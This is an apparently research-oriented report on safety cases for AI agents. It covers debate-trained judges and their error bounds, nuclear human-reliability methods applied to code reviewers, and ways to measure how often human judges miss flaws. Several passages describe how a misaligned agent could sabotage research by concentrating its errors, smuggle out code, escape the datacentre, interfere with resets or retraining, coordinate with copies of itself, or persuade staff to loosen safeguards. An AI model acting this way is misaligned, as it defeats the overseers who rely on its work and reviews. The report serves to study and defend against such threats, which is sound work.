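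A judge with a 1% error rate doesn't necessarily produce an agent with a 1% error rate. Li and colleagues' protocol has a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false claim in a three-level debate. The same mathematics applies to M's tree, so if the judge is wrong on some fraction of the questions that such debates end on, M can be wrong on up to 64 times that fraction. To be sure that M is wrong on at most 1% of questions, developers would need a judge who is wrong on no more than about 1 in 6,400. This is a rough estimate for the worst case, and scattered errors would do less damage.

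In the forum discussion of the sketch, Wei Dai also worried that the debaters might push the judge, human or model, onto questions unlike any it has seen before, where a person would answer in confusion or need a lot of time to think. The reply was that developers could keep deployment questions similar to those in training and also continue training the judge model. Dai thought this would be hard and pointed out that the same problem could arise while the debaters are still in training.

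### Keeping the error rate bounded

An agent that was honest in training may behave differently after deployment, because it meets new kinds of questions or because it was only pretending to be honest. Buhl and colleagues therefore propose to continue training throughout deployment. Debaters argue over every action the agent takes, on questions such as "is this the right next action?", and developers update the model every k steps using the same rewards as before. The agent's final paper gets a stricter check. A version of the model trained as a checker debates the paper n times, and developers use the paper only if it passes every time. A flaw that exploits a systematic error in the judge's decisions could still pass all n debates.

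The sketch gives a formula for how much harm can still get through. Regret is the total value lost compared with what a fully aligned agent would have achieved, and its bound is

O(ρk√T + ρε′T)

- T is the total number of decisions the agent makes.
- ρ is the most value that any single decision can lose.
- k is the number of steps between updates.
- ε′ is the fraction of questions the agent gets wrong at the end of debate training.
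- O(...) means "at most a constant multiple of" the expression inside.

The term ρk√T is the loss due to learning. It grows more slowly than the number of decisions, so its average per decision shrinks. The term ρε′T is the loss from mistakes that training doesn't correct, including those the judge rewards, and it grows in proportion to the number of decisions. If ρ is 1, k is 10 and ε′ is 1%, and we ignore the constant, then after 10,000 decisions the loss is 1,000 units from learning and 100 from uncorrected mistakes. After a million decisions, each loss is 10,000 units, and after 100 million, the loss from uncorrected mistakes is ten times the loss from learning. Updating the model more often reduces only the loss from learning. To reduce the rest, developers have to improve the training signal or limit how much damage one decision can do.

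This is why Buhl and colleagues distinguish between low-stakes and high-stakes contexts, following the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. A context is low-stakes if ρk is small compared with the total value at risk, so the agent can't do much damage before the next update. In a high-stakes context, a few bad decisions, or even one, can be disastrous.

### How many errors it takes to do harm

Because nobody knows where the judge's errors are or what they would lead to, Buhl and colleagues assume that every error does as much harm as a highly competent adversary could make it do. The agent could cause harm by producing false research, smuggling out malicious code or escaping from the datacentre, but they work through only the first in their sketch.

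One argument is that sabotaging research would take at least Z bad actions, such as faking data, running a misleading experiment or hiding a bug in the code, because the finished paper still has to get past the checker. The agent is then safe if its error rate, ε, is too low for it to take Z bad actions in one run. The argument is made without figures, so the ones here are invented. Suppose a run consists of 1,000 actions, ε is 1% and Z is 30. The agent averages 10 errors per run. If the errors are independent, the chance of 30 or more in a run is about 1 in 5 million.

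That figure depends heavily on the errors being independent. Suppose instead that they come in blocks of 30, perhaps because one of the judge's mistaken beliefs affects a whole experiment. To keep the average at 10 errors per run, a block has to occur in one run out of three, and every block is enough for sabotage. (If a run can contain more than one block, the chance is about 28%, because the same number of blocks is spread over fewer runs.) The error rate is still 1%, but the chance of disaster is more than a million times higher.

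If runs average 10 errors, at most one in three can have 30 or more, because a larger share would push the average above 10. In general, the chance of reaching Z errors in a run of n actions is at most nε/Z, however the errors are arranged. The table applies this bound to runs of 1,000 actions with an error rate of 1%.

| Bad actions needed (Z) | Chance per run if errors are independent | Highest possible chance at the same error rate |
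|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 1 in 5 million | 1 in 3 |
| 20 | About 1 in 300 | 1 in 2 |
| 10 | 54% | 100% |
| 1 | 99.996% | 100% |

A safety case that assumes a competent adversary should use the right-hand column, because an agent that wanted to sabotage research would concentrate its errors. For example, it could behave perfectly in two runs and save all its errors for the third. Buhl and colleagues suggest calculating with a probability distribution over ε instead of a single value, which would account for this if the distribution allowed the error rate to vary from run to run. Under the worst-case formula, a developer who wanted at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of sabotage per run would need an error rate of 0.003%, not 1%.

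Retraining limits the damage only if the judge notices the errors. The next update should then make them less likely, but if updates happen every 100 steps, a block of 30 could be over before the next one. If the judge rewards the errors, retraining makes them more likely.

The agent's runs also have to be isolated from one another. At 10 errors per run, three runs contain 30, so an agent that could continue its sabotage from one run to the next would soon have enough. Developers reset the datacentre to prevent this, but the agent might interfere with the reset. Copies of the same model might also coordinate without exchanging messages, because each can work out what the others will do. Z may also fall if the agent keeps training, since it may become more capable and need fewer bad actions to succeed.

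### Objections and replies

One forum commenter doubted that two superhuman debaters would end up explaining difficult truths to the judge, and expected a "manipulation tug-of-war" instead. Buhl and colleagues replied that they were also unsure, but thought that narrowing the debate to one small point would help, because a debater can lose over a single manipulative argument and can't hide it among many other claims.

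*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* reports an experiment from October 2026 that gives the objection some support. In it, 369 people each read one AI debate about a detective story and chose between the real culprit and an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical tactic such as jargon, extra length or fallacious reasoning. The tactics moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The researchers kept only manipulated debates that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so the average tactic may be weaker. But a debater trained to win would also keep the tactics that work. The experiment doesn't test Buhl and colleagues' reply, because the judges read whole debates rather than ruling on one small point.

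Debaters may also be able to influence people without saying anything false. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, study an older debate protocol in which one debater reports a long series of probabilities and the judge tolerates small inaccuracies. By shifting each report slightly in one direction, the debater can convey information about an unrelated matter with little effect on its chance of winning. The total amount of information can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues limit this by checking for a persistent shift across several rounds, which adds to the judge's work. The verdict can still be correct despite such influence, and the safety case's ε doesn't measure the influence because it counts only wrong answers. Buhl and colleagues had noted a similar gap, in that an agent could write misleading papers that contain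 no false statements.

Another commenter objected that the argument relies too heavily on exploration guarantees. In the worst case, a guarantee would have to ensure that the AI reveals anything it knows that people could check, even a password it would never find by trial and error during training. Ensuring this may be nearly as hard as aligning the AI. The commenter thought developers could still handle some cases at some levels of capability, and Buhl and colleagues assume an agent that is not extremely superhuman. They rely on the same guarantees to prevent collusion between the debaters, because a debater who keeps quiet about an opponent's mistake gives up a reward. They acknowledged that they didn't yet know whether any of their methods for obtaining the guarantees would work.

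They also agreed that the weakest part of the sketch is its claim that the setting can tolerate errors. They had not emphasized enough that the safeguards might not stay in place, for example because the agent persuades someone to relax them or tampers with its own retraining. They had spent less time on the error-tolerance claim because they eventually want an argument for high-stakes contexts, which would look quite different.

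Overall, they conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". They hope better methods will make it much stronger but aren't confident that all the gaps can be closed. The July 2026 version of the prover-estimator paper fills one of these gaps but still describes the sketch as having "a lot more holes to fill".

### When one error is enough

In a high-stakes context, Z may be 1, meaning a single error could cause a disaster. An agent that takes 1,000 actions with an error rate of 1% is then almost certain to cause one if its errors are independent. If the errors come in blocks of 30, the chance is lower but still about one in three. To be sure of keeping the chance at or below 1 in 1,000, developers would need an error rate of one in a million. Retraining doesn't help, because it corrects the agent only after the harm is done. Buhl and colleagues expect the most dangerous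 superhuman systems to be in this position. They still see a use for the low-stakes argument, since early systems under careful restrictions could do safety research that helps with later ones.

The paper suggests two ways of extending the argument. One is to hold the debate before the agent acts, have the agent propose many actions, and choose among them. The paper acknowledges that this isn't a complete solution. It would do little about a harmful action that the judge consistently prefers. The other is to hope that people make fewer mistakes when the consequences are severe, so that the remaining errors are mostly trivial. That may be true of ordinary mistakes, since a plan to delete a company's backups is easier to recognise as bad than a slightly biased statistic. But an agent trying to do serious harm would search for harmful actions that the judge wouldn't recognise as bad.

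## How nuclear safety cases justify reliance on fallible operators

The safety of a nuclear power plant can depend on a technician reopening a valve after maintenance, or on an operator starting a pump in time, and both will sometimes fail. Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), still allows safety cases to rely on people. But the company making the case has to show what each person must do, how they could get it wrong and what would happen if they did.

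The nuclear industry calls a premise that relies on an operator's action a human-based safety claim. ONR's *Human Reliability Analysis* (2022), a guide for the inspectors who assess safety cases, treats such a claim as substantiated once evidence shows that the action is feasible and sufficiently reliable. Both conditions matter because even an operator who almost never makes a mistake can't do a ten-minute job in five minutes. A company may rely on an operator action in its safety case only if the operator has enough time, enough information to diagnose the fault and suitable training. Existing plants also need written procedures that people actually follow.

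Estimating the probability of human error is the last step of human reliability analysis. The earlier steps are needed to establish which task the probability describes and under what conditions it holds.

### Finding every action the case relies on

The company starts by listing every human action that could affect safety, in every state of the plant, including shutdown and severe accidents. ONR sorts these actions into three types. The right-hand column of the table applies these types to the company whose reviewers check an AI agent's code.

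| Type | Failure in a nuclear plant | Similar failure in code review |
|---|---|---|
| A: before anything goes wrong | A technician miscalibrates a sensor, and nobody notices until an accident. | An engineer breaks an automated test that reviewers rely on. |
| B: starting the trouble | An operator's mistake during normal running sets off a fault. | An engineer gives the agent access it shouldn't have. |
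| C: responding to trouble | An operator fails to start emergency cooling. | A reviewer accepts a seriously flawed change. |

A safety case for the coding agent would naturally focus on type C, since that is the reviewer's job. Type A failures are easier to overlook because they do no harm at the time and stay hidden until someone needs the safeguard. ONR also wants companies to consider engineers, analysts, managers and directors, who may never touch the equipment.

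The company then has to justify relying on a person, since ONR prefers engineered safeguards where practicable. For each action still left to a person, it specifies how they will notice the need to act, decide what to do and confirm that the action worked. Confirmation is harder for code reviewers, who may never find out whether a change they accepted was sound, whereas an operator who starts a pump can look at the flow meter.

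### Working out how people could fail

Task analysis breaks an action into steps and compares the time they take with the time available. Analysts can do this around a table with drawings and procedures, but walking through the real plant or running a trial in a simulator gives better evidence. ONR wants the analysis to describe how people actually do the work, which may differ from the written procedures. It also warns against relying on operating records alone, because people under-report their failures.

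Analysts next look for errors, which are unintended, and violations, which are deliberate but not malicious departures from a rule. A code reviewer who misreads a line makes an error, while one who approves a long change unread to meet a deadline commits a violation. Better training may help reviewers avoid misreading code but will do little about deadline pressure.

Threatening people with punishment may not help either. The *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) describes a plant where management required technicians to follow written procedures step by step or lose wages. The technicians were highly skilled and barely glanced at the procedures. Often the open page didn't cover the job they were doing. The problem shrank only when someone rewrote the procedures to cut the excess words.

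Analysts ask what each likely failure would lead to and how people would recover from it. A test after maintenance counts as recovery only if it would reveal that particular mistake. Extra time also counts only if something would make people look again, such as an alarm or the arrival of a new shift.

Performance shaping factors are the features of a task and its surroundings that make people do it better or worse. They include the layout of the controls, the quality of the procedures, training, supervision, workload and fitness for duty. They can change during an accident, such as when smoke spreads or an alarm fails. When analysts find a factor that makes failure more likely, ONR expects the company to look for a way to improve it, not just enter a higher error probability.

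The last qualitative step is to look for dependence, the degree to which one human error makes another more likely. Two actions are more likely to fail together if the same person does both, or if they are close in time, happen in the same place or rely on the same instrument. The company can often reduce this dependence by giving the second person a different instrument or a different part of the job.

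People can also depend too much on machines. An operator who trusts the automatic shutdown system may be slow to act when it fails. Similarly, a code reviewer who knows that an automated monitor has scanned a change may read it less carefully. A safety case that counted the monitor and the reviewer as independent safeguards would then overstate the protection.

### Estimating how often a checker fails

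Some nuclear safety cases need a number for human error. For these, analysts estimate a human error probability, the chance that a person fails at a defined task under defined conditions. If they take the probability from a database, they have to show that the data came from conditions similar to those of the task. A second analyst should be able to repeat the work and get a similar answer.

Swain and Guttmann's handbook is a major source of such numbers. They wrote it for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the method in it goes by the name THERP, short for Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. Their 1980 draft includes these estimates for a person who checks somebody else's work:

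| Kind of check | Chance of missing an error |
|---|---|
| Routine check without written materials | 20% |
| Routine check with a checklist or written procedure | 10% |
| Special one-off check, such as a supervisor watching a novice | 5% |
| Hands-on check that involves taking measurements | 1% |

Swain and Guttmann had no objective data on checkers in nuclear plants, so they extrapolated from studies of factory inspectors and from their own experience in weapons production. They gave the 10% figure a range of 5% to 50%. The factory inspectors had found between 30% and 90% of the defects. They did worst when no more than 1% of items were defective, when the work was passive, and when they had to look for several kinds of defect at once. All three conditions apply to someone who reads 1,000 code changes to find one with a serious flaw.

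The estimates also assume that the checker can see whether something is wrong without interpreting it, as when checking whether a valve is open or shut. A code reviewer, however, has to work out what the code will do.

### Adding a second reviewer

In the code-review example, the agent submits 10 seriously flawed changes a month and the reviewer accepts 2 of them. Suppose the company adds a second reviewer who also reads every change and, working alone, would miss 10% of serious flaws. If the two reviewers' misses were independent, 0.2 flawed changes a month would get past both, or about one every five months.

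But the changes that matter are the ones the first reviewer missed, and the second reviewer may miss more than 10% of those. The chance of failing at one task given failure at the task before it is called a conditional human error probability. THERP has five levels of dependence, each with its own formula for this probability. In the formulas, k is the chance that the second person fails if the two tasks are independent, here 10%.

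| Dependence | Formula | Second reviewer's miss rate on flaws the first missed | Flawed changes accepted per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 10% | 0.20 |
| Low | (1 + 19k) / 20 | 14.5% | 0.29 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k) / 7 | 22.9% | 0.46 |
| High | (1 + k) / 2 | 55% | 1.10 |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 2.00 |

The analyst has to choose the level of dependence by judgment, and the choice makes a tenfold difference to the result. Swain and Guttmann suggest a higher level when the tasks are close together in time, space or purpose, and when the people have similar training and status. An analyst who is unsure between two levels should take the higher one.

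For a routine check by several people in turn, Swain and Guttmann assume high dependence between checkers and give no credit for more than two. Later checkers don't expect to find anything and may regard the job as make-work. Even the first checker can overlook a clearly visible mistake after deciding that the operator is reliable. In one experiment at an electronics plant, the first inspection found 45% of the defects and the next two each found about another 15%. Three independent inspections as good as the first would have found 83% of the defects, rather than about 75%. Inspections after the sixth found essentially nothing. Swain and Guttmann expected checking in ordinary plant work to be worse, because the inspectors knew they were in an experiment and treated it as a challenge.

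The formulas also imply that the company would catch more flaws by making the second reviewer more independent than by hiring a more accurate one. At high dependence, replacing the second reviewer with one whose own miss rate is only 1% reduces the accepted flaws from 1.10 a month to 1.01. Keeping the same reviewer but lowering the dependence from high to low reduces them to 0.29. The company might lower the dependence by hiding the first reviewer's verdict, or by having the second reviewer test the code instead of reading it again.

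People can repeat some mistakes even when they check their work after a break. Swain and Guttmann give the example of a person checking their own tax return. If the person immediately adds up a column again in the same way, the second attempt is highly dependent on the first. Adding from the bottom up lowers the dependence, and waiting a day may remove it. But if an instruction on the form is ambiguous, the person will probably misread it the same way the next day, so the dependence is high or complete. Similarly, a reviewer who misunderstands what a change is meant to do will probably misunderstand it again on a second look, and a colleague who reads the same misleading description will probably make the same mistake.

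An error can also make success at a later task more likely, an effect that Herberger and Boring, of Idaho National Laboratory, discuss as negative dependence. THERP's failure formulas leave this out, although Swain and Guttmann recognise that a checker may take extra care over a novice's work.

### One technician, three instruments

The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, on which Swain and Guttmann worked, applied these ideas to a calibration job. A technician had to check three safety settings with the same test equipment. If errors on the three settings were independent, each with a 1% chance, the probability of getting all three wrong would be one in a million.

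The analysts went through the job step by step and found a more likely way for the technician to get all three settings wrong. There was a 1% chance that the technician would set up the test equipment incorrectly, which would make all three settings appear to need adjustment. The technician would adjust the first without suspecting anything. The analysts judged that there was a 90% chance the technician would become suspicious when the second also seemed to be off, and would recheck the equipment. A technician who wasn't suspicious by then would adjust the second and third settings as well. The probability of getting all three wrong was therefore 1% × 100% × 10% × 100%, or 1 in 1,000, which is a thousand times higher than the figure for separate mistakes.

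In the handbook, Swain and Guttmann refined the example by separating small faults in the set-up from large ones. They estimated that a large fault would arouse suspicion at the first setting 90% of the time and, failing that, at the next one 99% of the time. If half of the faults are large, the overall probability falls to about 1 in 2,000. They didn't use the standard formulas because they had more confidence in a direct judgment about this particular job. The result therefore depends on how accurate their 90% estimate is.

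### Limits on very small probabilities

Conditional probabilities account for direct dependence, in which one failure affects the next. Several actions can also fail because of a shared background condition, such as an overworked team or a poor safety culture. ONR calls this indirect dependence, and companies allow for it with a human performance limiting value. This is the lowest probability of human failure that a safety case may claim for a whole sequence of events, however many people are involved.

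Suppose the limiting value, the lowest combined probability of operator error that a safety case can claim, is 1 in 10,000 (an invented figure). If the conditional probabilities multiply to 1 in 2 million, the safety case has to use 1 in 10,000 instead. A result of 1 in 500 is already above the limiting value, so it stays the same. The limiting value also allows for errors that nobody predicted. When the predicted errors have a combined probability of 1 in 2 million, an unpredicted one could easily be more likely than all of them together. ONR requires companies to analyse direct dependence before they apply the limiting value.

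ONR also alerts its inspectors to any claim that the probability of an error, or a combination of errors, is below 1 in 100,000. It doesn't forbid such claims, but the inspector may check whether the company could have used an engineered safeguard instead, whether it analysed dependence across the whole sequence and whether it considered reasonable ways to reduce the risk.

Multiplying error rates can easily produce such a figure. If six code reviewers each miss 10% of serious flaws and their errors are independent, all six will miss the same flaw one time in a million. Under Swain and Guttmann's rule, the first reviewer misses 10% of the flaws, the second misses about half of those, and the other four are assumed to catch nothing more. A flaw then gets past all six about 1 time in 20, which is 50,000 times as often.

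### Assuming that the human always fails

A company may try to avoid all this analysis by setting every human error probability to 1. If the calculated risk still meets the regulator's target, the plant appears safe whatever its operators do. The equivalent for an AI company would be to show that the agent can do no serious harm even if the reviewer approves everything.

ONR doesn't accept this as a reason to skip the analysis, partly because the calculation covers only the errors that somebody has identified. Setting the probability of "the operator fails to start the pump" to 1 doesn't cover an operator who misdiagnoses the fault and switches off a safety system that was working. In the AI case, "the reviewer approves everything" doesn't cover an engineer who loosens the agent's restrictions because it keeps asking for more access. The company therefore still has to search for errors, and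 for links between them, before it can know that it has set every error's probability to 1.

ONR also objects that British law requires the company to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, and a plant that meets its target may still have a confusing control panel that would be cheap to fix. Each human error also puts a demand on an engineered safety system, which may itself fail. And a company that has shown on paper that human error doesn't matter may come to tolerate it, or use the result to justify poorer design. Inspectors should still ask for evidence that people can do any task that is significant to safety.

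The legal duty wouldn't automatically apply to an AI developer in another country, but the objection about unidentified errors would, because it concerns whether the calculation is right. The calculation is still worth doing, since a system that stays within its risk target when the known human safeguards fail is preferable to one that depends on them.

ONR is wary of two other shortcuts. A company may use a deliberately pessimistic error probability in place of analysis, but that doesn't show that operators can do the task at all. Or it may argue that operators will rarely have to perform the action. ONR replies that rare tasks are unfamiliar and so need more analysis. The second objection would also apply to an AI company that expects its staff to shut down a misbehaving agent but has never had them practise it.

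### How far to trust the numbers

Swain and Guttmann claimed only that their probabilities were adequate for comparing different arrangements of equipment and procedures within a plant, and for rough comparisons between plants. Deciding whether a second reviewer is worth adding is a comparison of this sort. Certifying that exactly 0.46 flawed changes will get through each month would require much more accurate probabilities.

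Independent tests give the older methods some support. Bell and Holroyd (2009) examined 35 methods in *Review of human reliability assessment methods*, a report for Britain's workplace safety regulator, and judged 17 potentially useful. They cite a 1997 validation in which THERP and two other methods were all reasonably accurate and none clearly beat the others. Critics say these early methods neglect context, organisational factors and errors in which an operator does something harmful rather than failing to act. Researchers developed a second generation of methods to address some of these gaps, but Bell and Holroyd found that nobody had yet validated them empirically.

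The dependence formulas have weaker support. Swain and Guttmann chose these formulas because they gave believable answers. They had rejected one scale because its joint probabilities were unrealistically low, and another because its step from zero to low dependence was too large. They described their choice as interim, but Yang and Park (2026) observe in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that analysts have used the formulas unchanged for more than four decades.

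Yang and Park rewrote the five formulas as one, a + (1 − a)k, where a is the degree of dependence. The degree of dependence is 5% at THERP's low level, about 14% at the moderate level and 50% at the high level. They estimated a from the mistakes of student operators raising the power of a simulated reactor. The estimates for eight pairs of actions ranged from about 20% to 100%.

If these estimates held up, THERP's low and moderate levels would be too optimistic for such tasks. But each estimate comes from only 12 to 16 trials, and one of the 100% estimates reflects a single student who failed both actions. For all eight pairs, somebody failed both actions in at least one trial, so the list leaves out any pair whose estimate would have been zero. Yang and Park call their analysis preliminary, and it is more useful as a method for measuring dependence than as a source of values.

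Computer interfaces add a further difficulty because the usual methods predate them. Research for the regulator had already found that these methods can perform poorly on errors people make with computers. ONR commissioned a study of what to do about this, Frazer Nash's *The Assurance of Human Computer Interfaces and Interactions* (2020). The problem had come up in all three new reactor designs that ONR had assessed by then, and both the regulator and the companies had found it difficult.

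Frazer Nash concluded that a convincing number for operator error would require a method that can identify and quantify cognitive errors, such as misunderstanding what a display means, and that none was fully developed. Companies therefore have to rely more on qualitative evidence that their designers looked for possible errors and reduced them. A search outside the nuclear industry found very little of use except work on aircraft cockpits. This gap matters for AI oversight because a person who judges a model's output works almost entirely through a computer, and most of the likely mistakes are cognitive.

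### What carries over to judging AI output

The same order of analysis also works well for a company that wants to rely on a code reviewer. Before estimating a miss rate, and without a theory of AI, the company can list everyone else whose mistakes would undermine the review, watch how reviewers really work, find out what makes them fail and look for links between them.

ONR also considers it good practice to keep a register of every human action that a safety case relies on, along with the equipment, training and staffing each action needs. Anyone planning a change to the plant can then see which claims it would affect. An AI company could keep a similar register. If its safety case relies on the premise that reviewers have at least 20 minutes for each change, and the agent starts submitting twice as many changes, the register would show that the company needs more reviewers or a new premise.

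Error rates from nuclear plants transfer poorly to the review of AI systems' work. Nuclear tasks have a defined end state, so an analyst can say what success is and how long it should take. Checking whether a valve is shut is very different from judging whether an AI system's research paper is misleading. Swain and Guttmann's 10% figure applies to the first kind of task, and nobody has a comparable figure for the second. A company can narrow the gap by replacing judgments with observations, for example by giving reviewers a test to run instead of asking for their opinion.

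AI companies also have less data on how often reviewers miss mistakes. Nuclear operators can rehearse the same accident on a simulator for years, and a valve behaves much the same from one decade to the next. AI companies replace their models within months, and each new model may make different mistakes, so miss rates measured on the old model's output may not apply to the new one.

The largest difference is that an AI model may adapt to its judge. A model trained on a judge's verdicts can drift towards the flaws that the judge accepts, whereas a valve doesn't become harder to inspect when inspectors keep overlooking the same fault. Nuclear analysts treat an error probability as a feature of a person, a task and its conditions, so they can expect it to stay roughly the same while those do. But a judge's miss rate can rise as a model trains, even if the judge, the instructions and the working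 conditions stay the same. The company would have to keep measuring that rate during training, using flaws from the latest version of the model.

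## Measuring how often human judges of AI output are wrong

To measure a reviewer's miss rate, a company needs to count how many outputs known to be bad the reviewer accepts. It can identify bad outputs by setting tasks with known answers, planting flaws in real work, having a slower and better-equipped panel recheck the reviewer's verdicts, or waiting for missed flaws to cause trouble. Published measurements are still scarce. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue in *AI alignment is a human problem* that researchers have barely examined the human judgments developers rely on at every stage of training.

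### Tasks with known answers

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the larger tests, run at Google DeepMind, in which 475 people checked 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. More careful raters had already labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate. Individuals matched those labels 75.1% of the time, and the majority verdict on each sentence, from five or six people on average, matched 80.6% of the time. If five people were each right 75% of the time and made independent errors, their majority would be right about 90% of the time, so the participants must often have made the same mistakes.

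A safety case would need the miss rate, which these accuracy figures don't reveal.

Error rates also vary widely between tasks. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave more than 420 people questions from nine existing tests. Individuals were right 78% of the time on Hidden Agenda, a test of spotting deception, but only 44% of the time on SHADE-Arena, a test of catching hidden sabotage by AI agents. Both are supposed to measure whether people can detect deception, yet a company that tested its reviewers on the first would badly overestimate their accuracy on the second.

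The method also can't measure how often judges are wrong about the outputs that worry people most, because it only works on tasks whose answers somebody has been able to work out.

### Planting flaws

In seeded-flaw testing, the company hides known flaws in the work a reviewer ordinarily checks and counts how many the reviewer accepts. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) describes Threat Image Projection, a system that airports in many countries use to do this. It inserts a picture of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag and tells screeners who spot it that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly score falls below a set standard have to retrain.

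A software company could do something similar by taking correct code changes, adding a flaw to each before review, and removing any that the reviewer accepts so that they don't reach customers. Unlike a separate exam, this measures reviewers at their own desks with their usual workload.

But somebody has to think of each flaw, so the test leaves out kinds nobody has thought of. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) collects flawed solutions to problems in medicine, maths, science, coding and Lojban, an invented language. Some contain mistakes that AI models made unprompted, and others contain flaws that an expert or a model inserted deliberately. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that this mix may differ from what a deceptive model would produce.

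It also shows why a test should ask reviewers what is wrong, not only whether something is. Programmers who read arguments about whether a piece of code worked could usually tell whether the verdict was correct, but they identified the actual error in only 60% of the flawed arguments. When the verdict was correct but the reasoning was bad, they found the error 26% of the time. A clinician who checked medical answers named the error in 34% of the flawed ones. Part of the shortfall may come from the marking, since an AI model compared each explanation with an expert's, and experts often disagree about where an argument goes wrong. Still, a reviewer who rejects a planted flaw for the wrong reason passes the test and may well accept the next flaw of the same kind.

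### How many trials it takes

Suppose the company plants 500 serious flaws and its reviewers miss 100. The best estimate of their miss rate is 20%, but the true rate could be higher if they were lucky. The 95% upper bound, which is the highest miss rate at which they would still have at least a 5% chance of missing 100 or fewer, is about 23%. So at 95% confidence, the result doesn't support the company's premise that reviewers accept "at most 20%" of serious flaws. Supporting it would require them to miss no more than about 84 of the 500.

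The calculation is simplest when the reviewers miss nothing. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of catching n flaws in a row is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this equal to 5% gives an upper bound on p of about 3/n, so supporting a miss rate below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 planted flaws with no misses. If the reviewers miss one, the company needs about 4,700.

| Planted flaws | Missed | Observed miss rate | 95% upper bound |
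|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 20% | 32% |
| 500 | 100 | 20% | 23% |
| 500 | 0 | 0% | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0% | 0.1% |
| 3,000 | 1 | 0.03% | 0.16% |

Only flawed items count as trials. The coding agent's work contains about 10 serious flaws a month, so collecting 3,000 without planting any would take 25 years. Planting them is faster, but reviewing them at 20 minutes each would still take 1,000 hours. For a miss rate of 1 in 100,000, the level at which Britain's nuclear inspectors become wary, the company would need 300,000 flaws.

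The bounds assume that the trials are independent. If ten reviewers each check 50 planted flaws and some reviewers are much better than others, the company learns less than it would from 500 independent trials. With a correlation of just 0.1 between verdicts from the same reviewer, the 500 trials give only as much information as about 85 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 23% to about 28%. If the planted flaws are easier to spot than real ones, the estimated error rate will be too low, and running more trials will only narrow the bounds around that wrong estimate.

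### How many flaws are in the stream

To estimate how many flaws its agent submits, a company needs to know the reviewer's miss rate as well as how many flaws the reviewer catches. If the reviewer catches 8 flaws and misses a fraction m of all flaws, the estimate is 8/(1 − m), which is 10 flaws if the miss rate is 20%, 16 if it is 50% and 80 if it is 90%. Because of chance, the estimate would be uncertain even if the company knew that the miss rate was exactly 20%. Catching 8 flaws would then be unsurprising if the agent had submitted anywhere from 8 to 13.

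Rechecking a sample of accepted changes is a poor way to measure the reviewer's miss rate when flaws are rare. Suppose an expert panel that never errs rechecks 500 of the 9,992 changes the reviewer accepted and finds no flaws. The upper bound on the flawed share is then 0.6%, or about 60 missed flaws. Since the reviewer caught 8, the miss rate could be as high as 88%. The company should expect the panel to find nothing even if two of the accepted changes are flawed, because a sample of 500 has only about a 10% chance of including at least one of them.

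A company can also estimate how many flaws its reviewers miss by having two of them work separately and comparing what they find. Biologists use the same method to count the fish in a lake. They tag some, release them and see what share of the next catch carries tags. Suppose there are 100 flaws, of which Ann finds 80 and Ben finds 90. If their misses are independent, Ben will find about 72 of Ann's 80, or 90%. The company can then infer that the 90 flaws Ben found are about 90% of the total, so there are about 100 flaws in all.

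But suppose they tend to overlook the same flaws, and Ben finds 78 of Ann's 80. The estimate falls to 80 × 90/78, or about 92. Together they have found 92 different flaws, so the company would conclude that none are left when there are still 8.

The company can also wait for missed flaws to surface. This method counts real flaws, including kinds that nobody thought to plant, but it gives only a minimum miss rate. If the reviewer caught 8 flaws and one more breaks something within six months, the miss rate was at least 1 in 9. A flaw that leaks data may take years to surface, and one that an agent inserted for later use may surface only when it does damage. By then the company will probably have replaced the agent, and the miss rate for the old one may not apply to its replacement.

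### Where nobody knows the right answer

If there is no answer key, the company can compare a judge with people who have more time, expertise or help. *ATBench* (2026), a collection of records of AI agents at work, includes a small comparison of this type. Three graduate students with experience in agent safety each labelled 50 unsafe runs, and the researchers compared their answers with the collection's audited labels. The students matched the labels about 85% of the time on where the risk came from and what harm it could do, but one of them matched only 60% of the time on how the agent had failed. Mistakes that the students share with the auditors don't show up in these figures.

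Sometimes even experts have no better method than the judge. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well AI models can choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research, and could compare their choices only with the opinions of other researchers. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored 135 AI-written proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

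At first, researchers agreed on which proposal was better 53% of the time, against 50% by chance. Discussion alone didn't raise agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement reached 68% only among judgments that a researcher had both discussed and marked as strongly confident. For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues also required a gap of at least two points between the two scores. That left 92 pairs, and they estimate that experienced researchers agree with the labels on those pairs 77% of the time.

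The 77% therefore describes clear cases, as picked out by a confident judge. It can't be applied to the many comparisons that the filters removed, which someone who has to approve or reject every proposal can't skip. The estimate is also rough because it rests on only 85 pairs. The 95% interval would be about 67% to 85% if the pairs were independent, but they aren't, because the same proposals appear in several pairs. In many pairs, no single outside researcher had scored both proposals, so the estimate combines scores from different people. Baig and colleagues get 83% when they use only pairs in which the same outside researcher scored both proposals, but that covers just 50 of the 92 pairs.

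Agreement also puts only a lower limit on how often judges are wrong. If one proposal in each pair really is better, then either the label or the second opinion must be wrong whenever they differ. Disagreement on 23% of pairs therefore means that the two are wrong at least 11.5% of the time on average. If their errors were independent and equally common, each would be wrong about 13% of the time. But the true error rates could be much higher, because the whole field could share a mistaken view of which research is promising.

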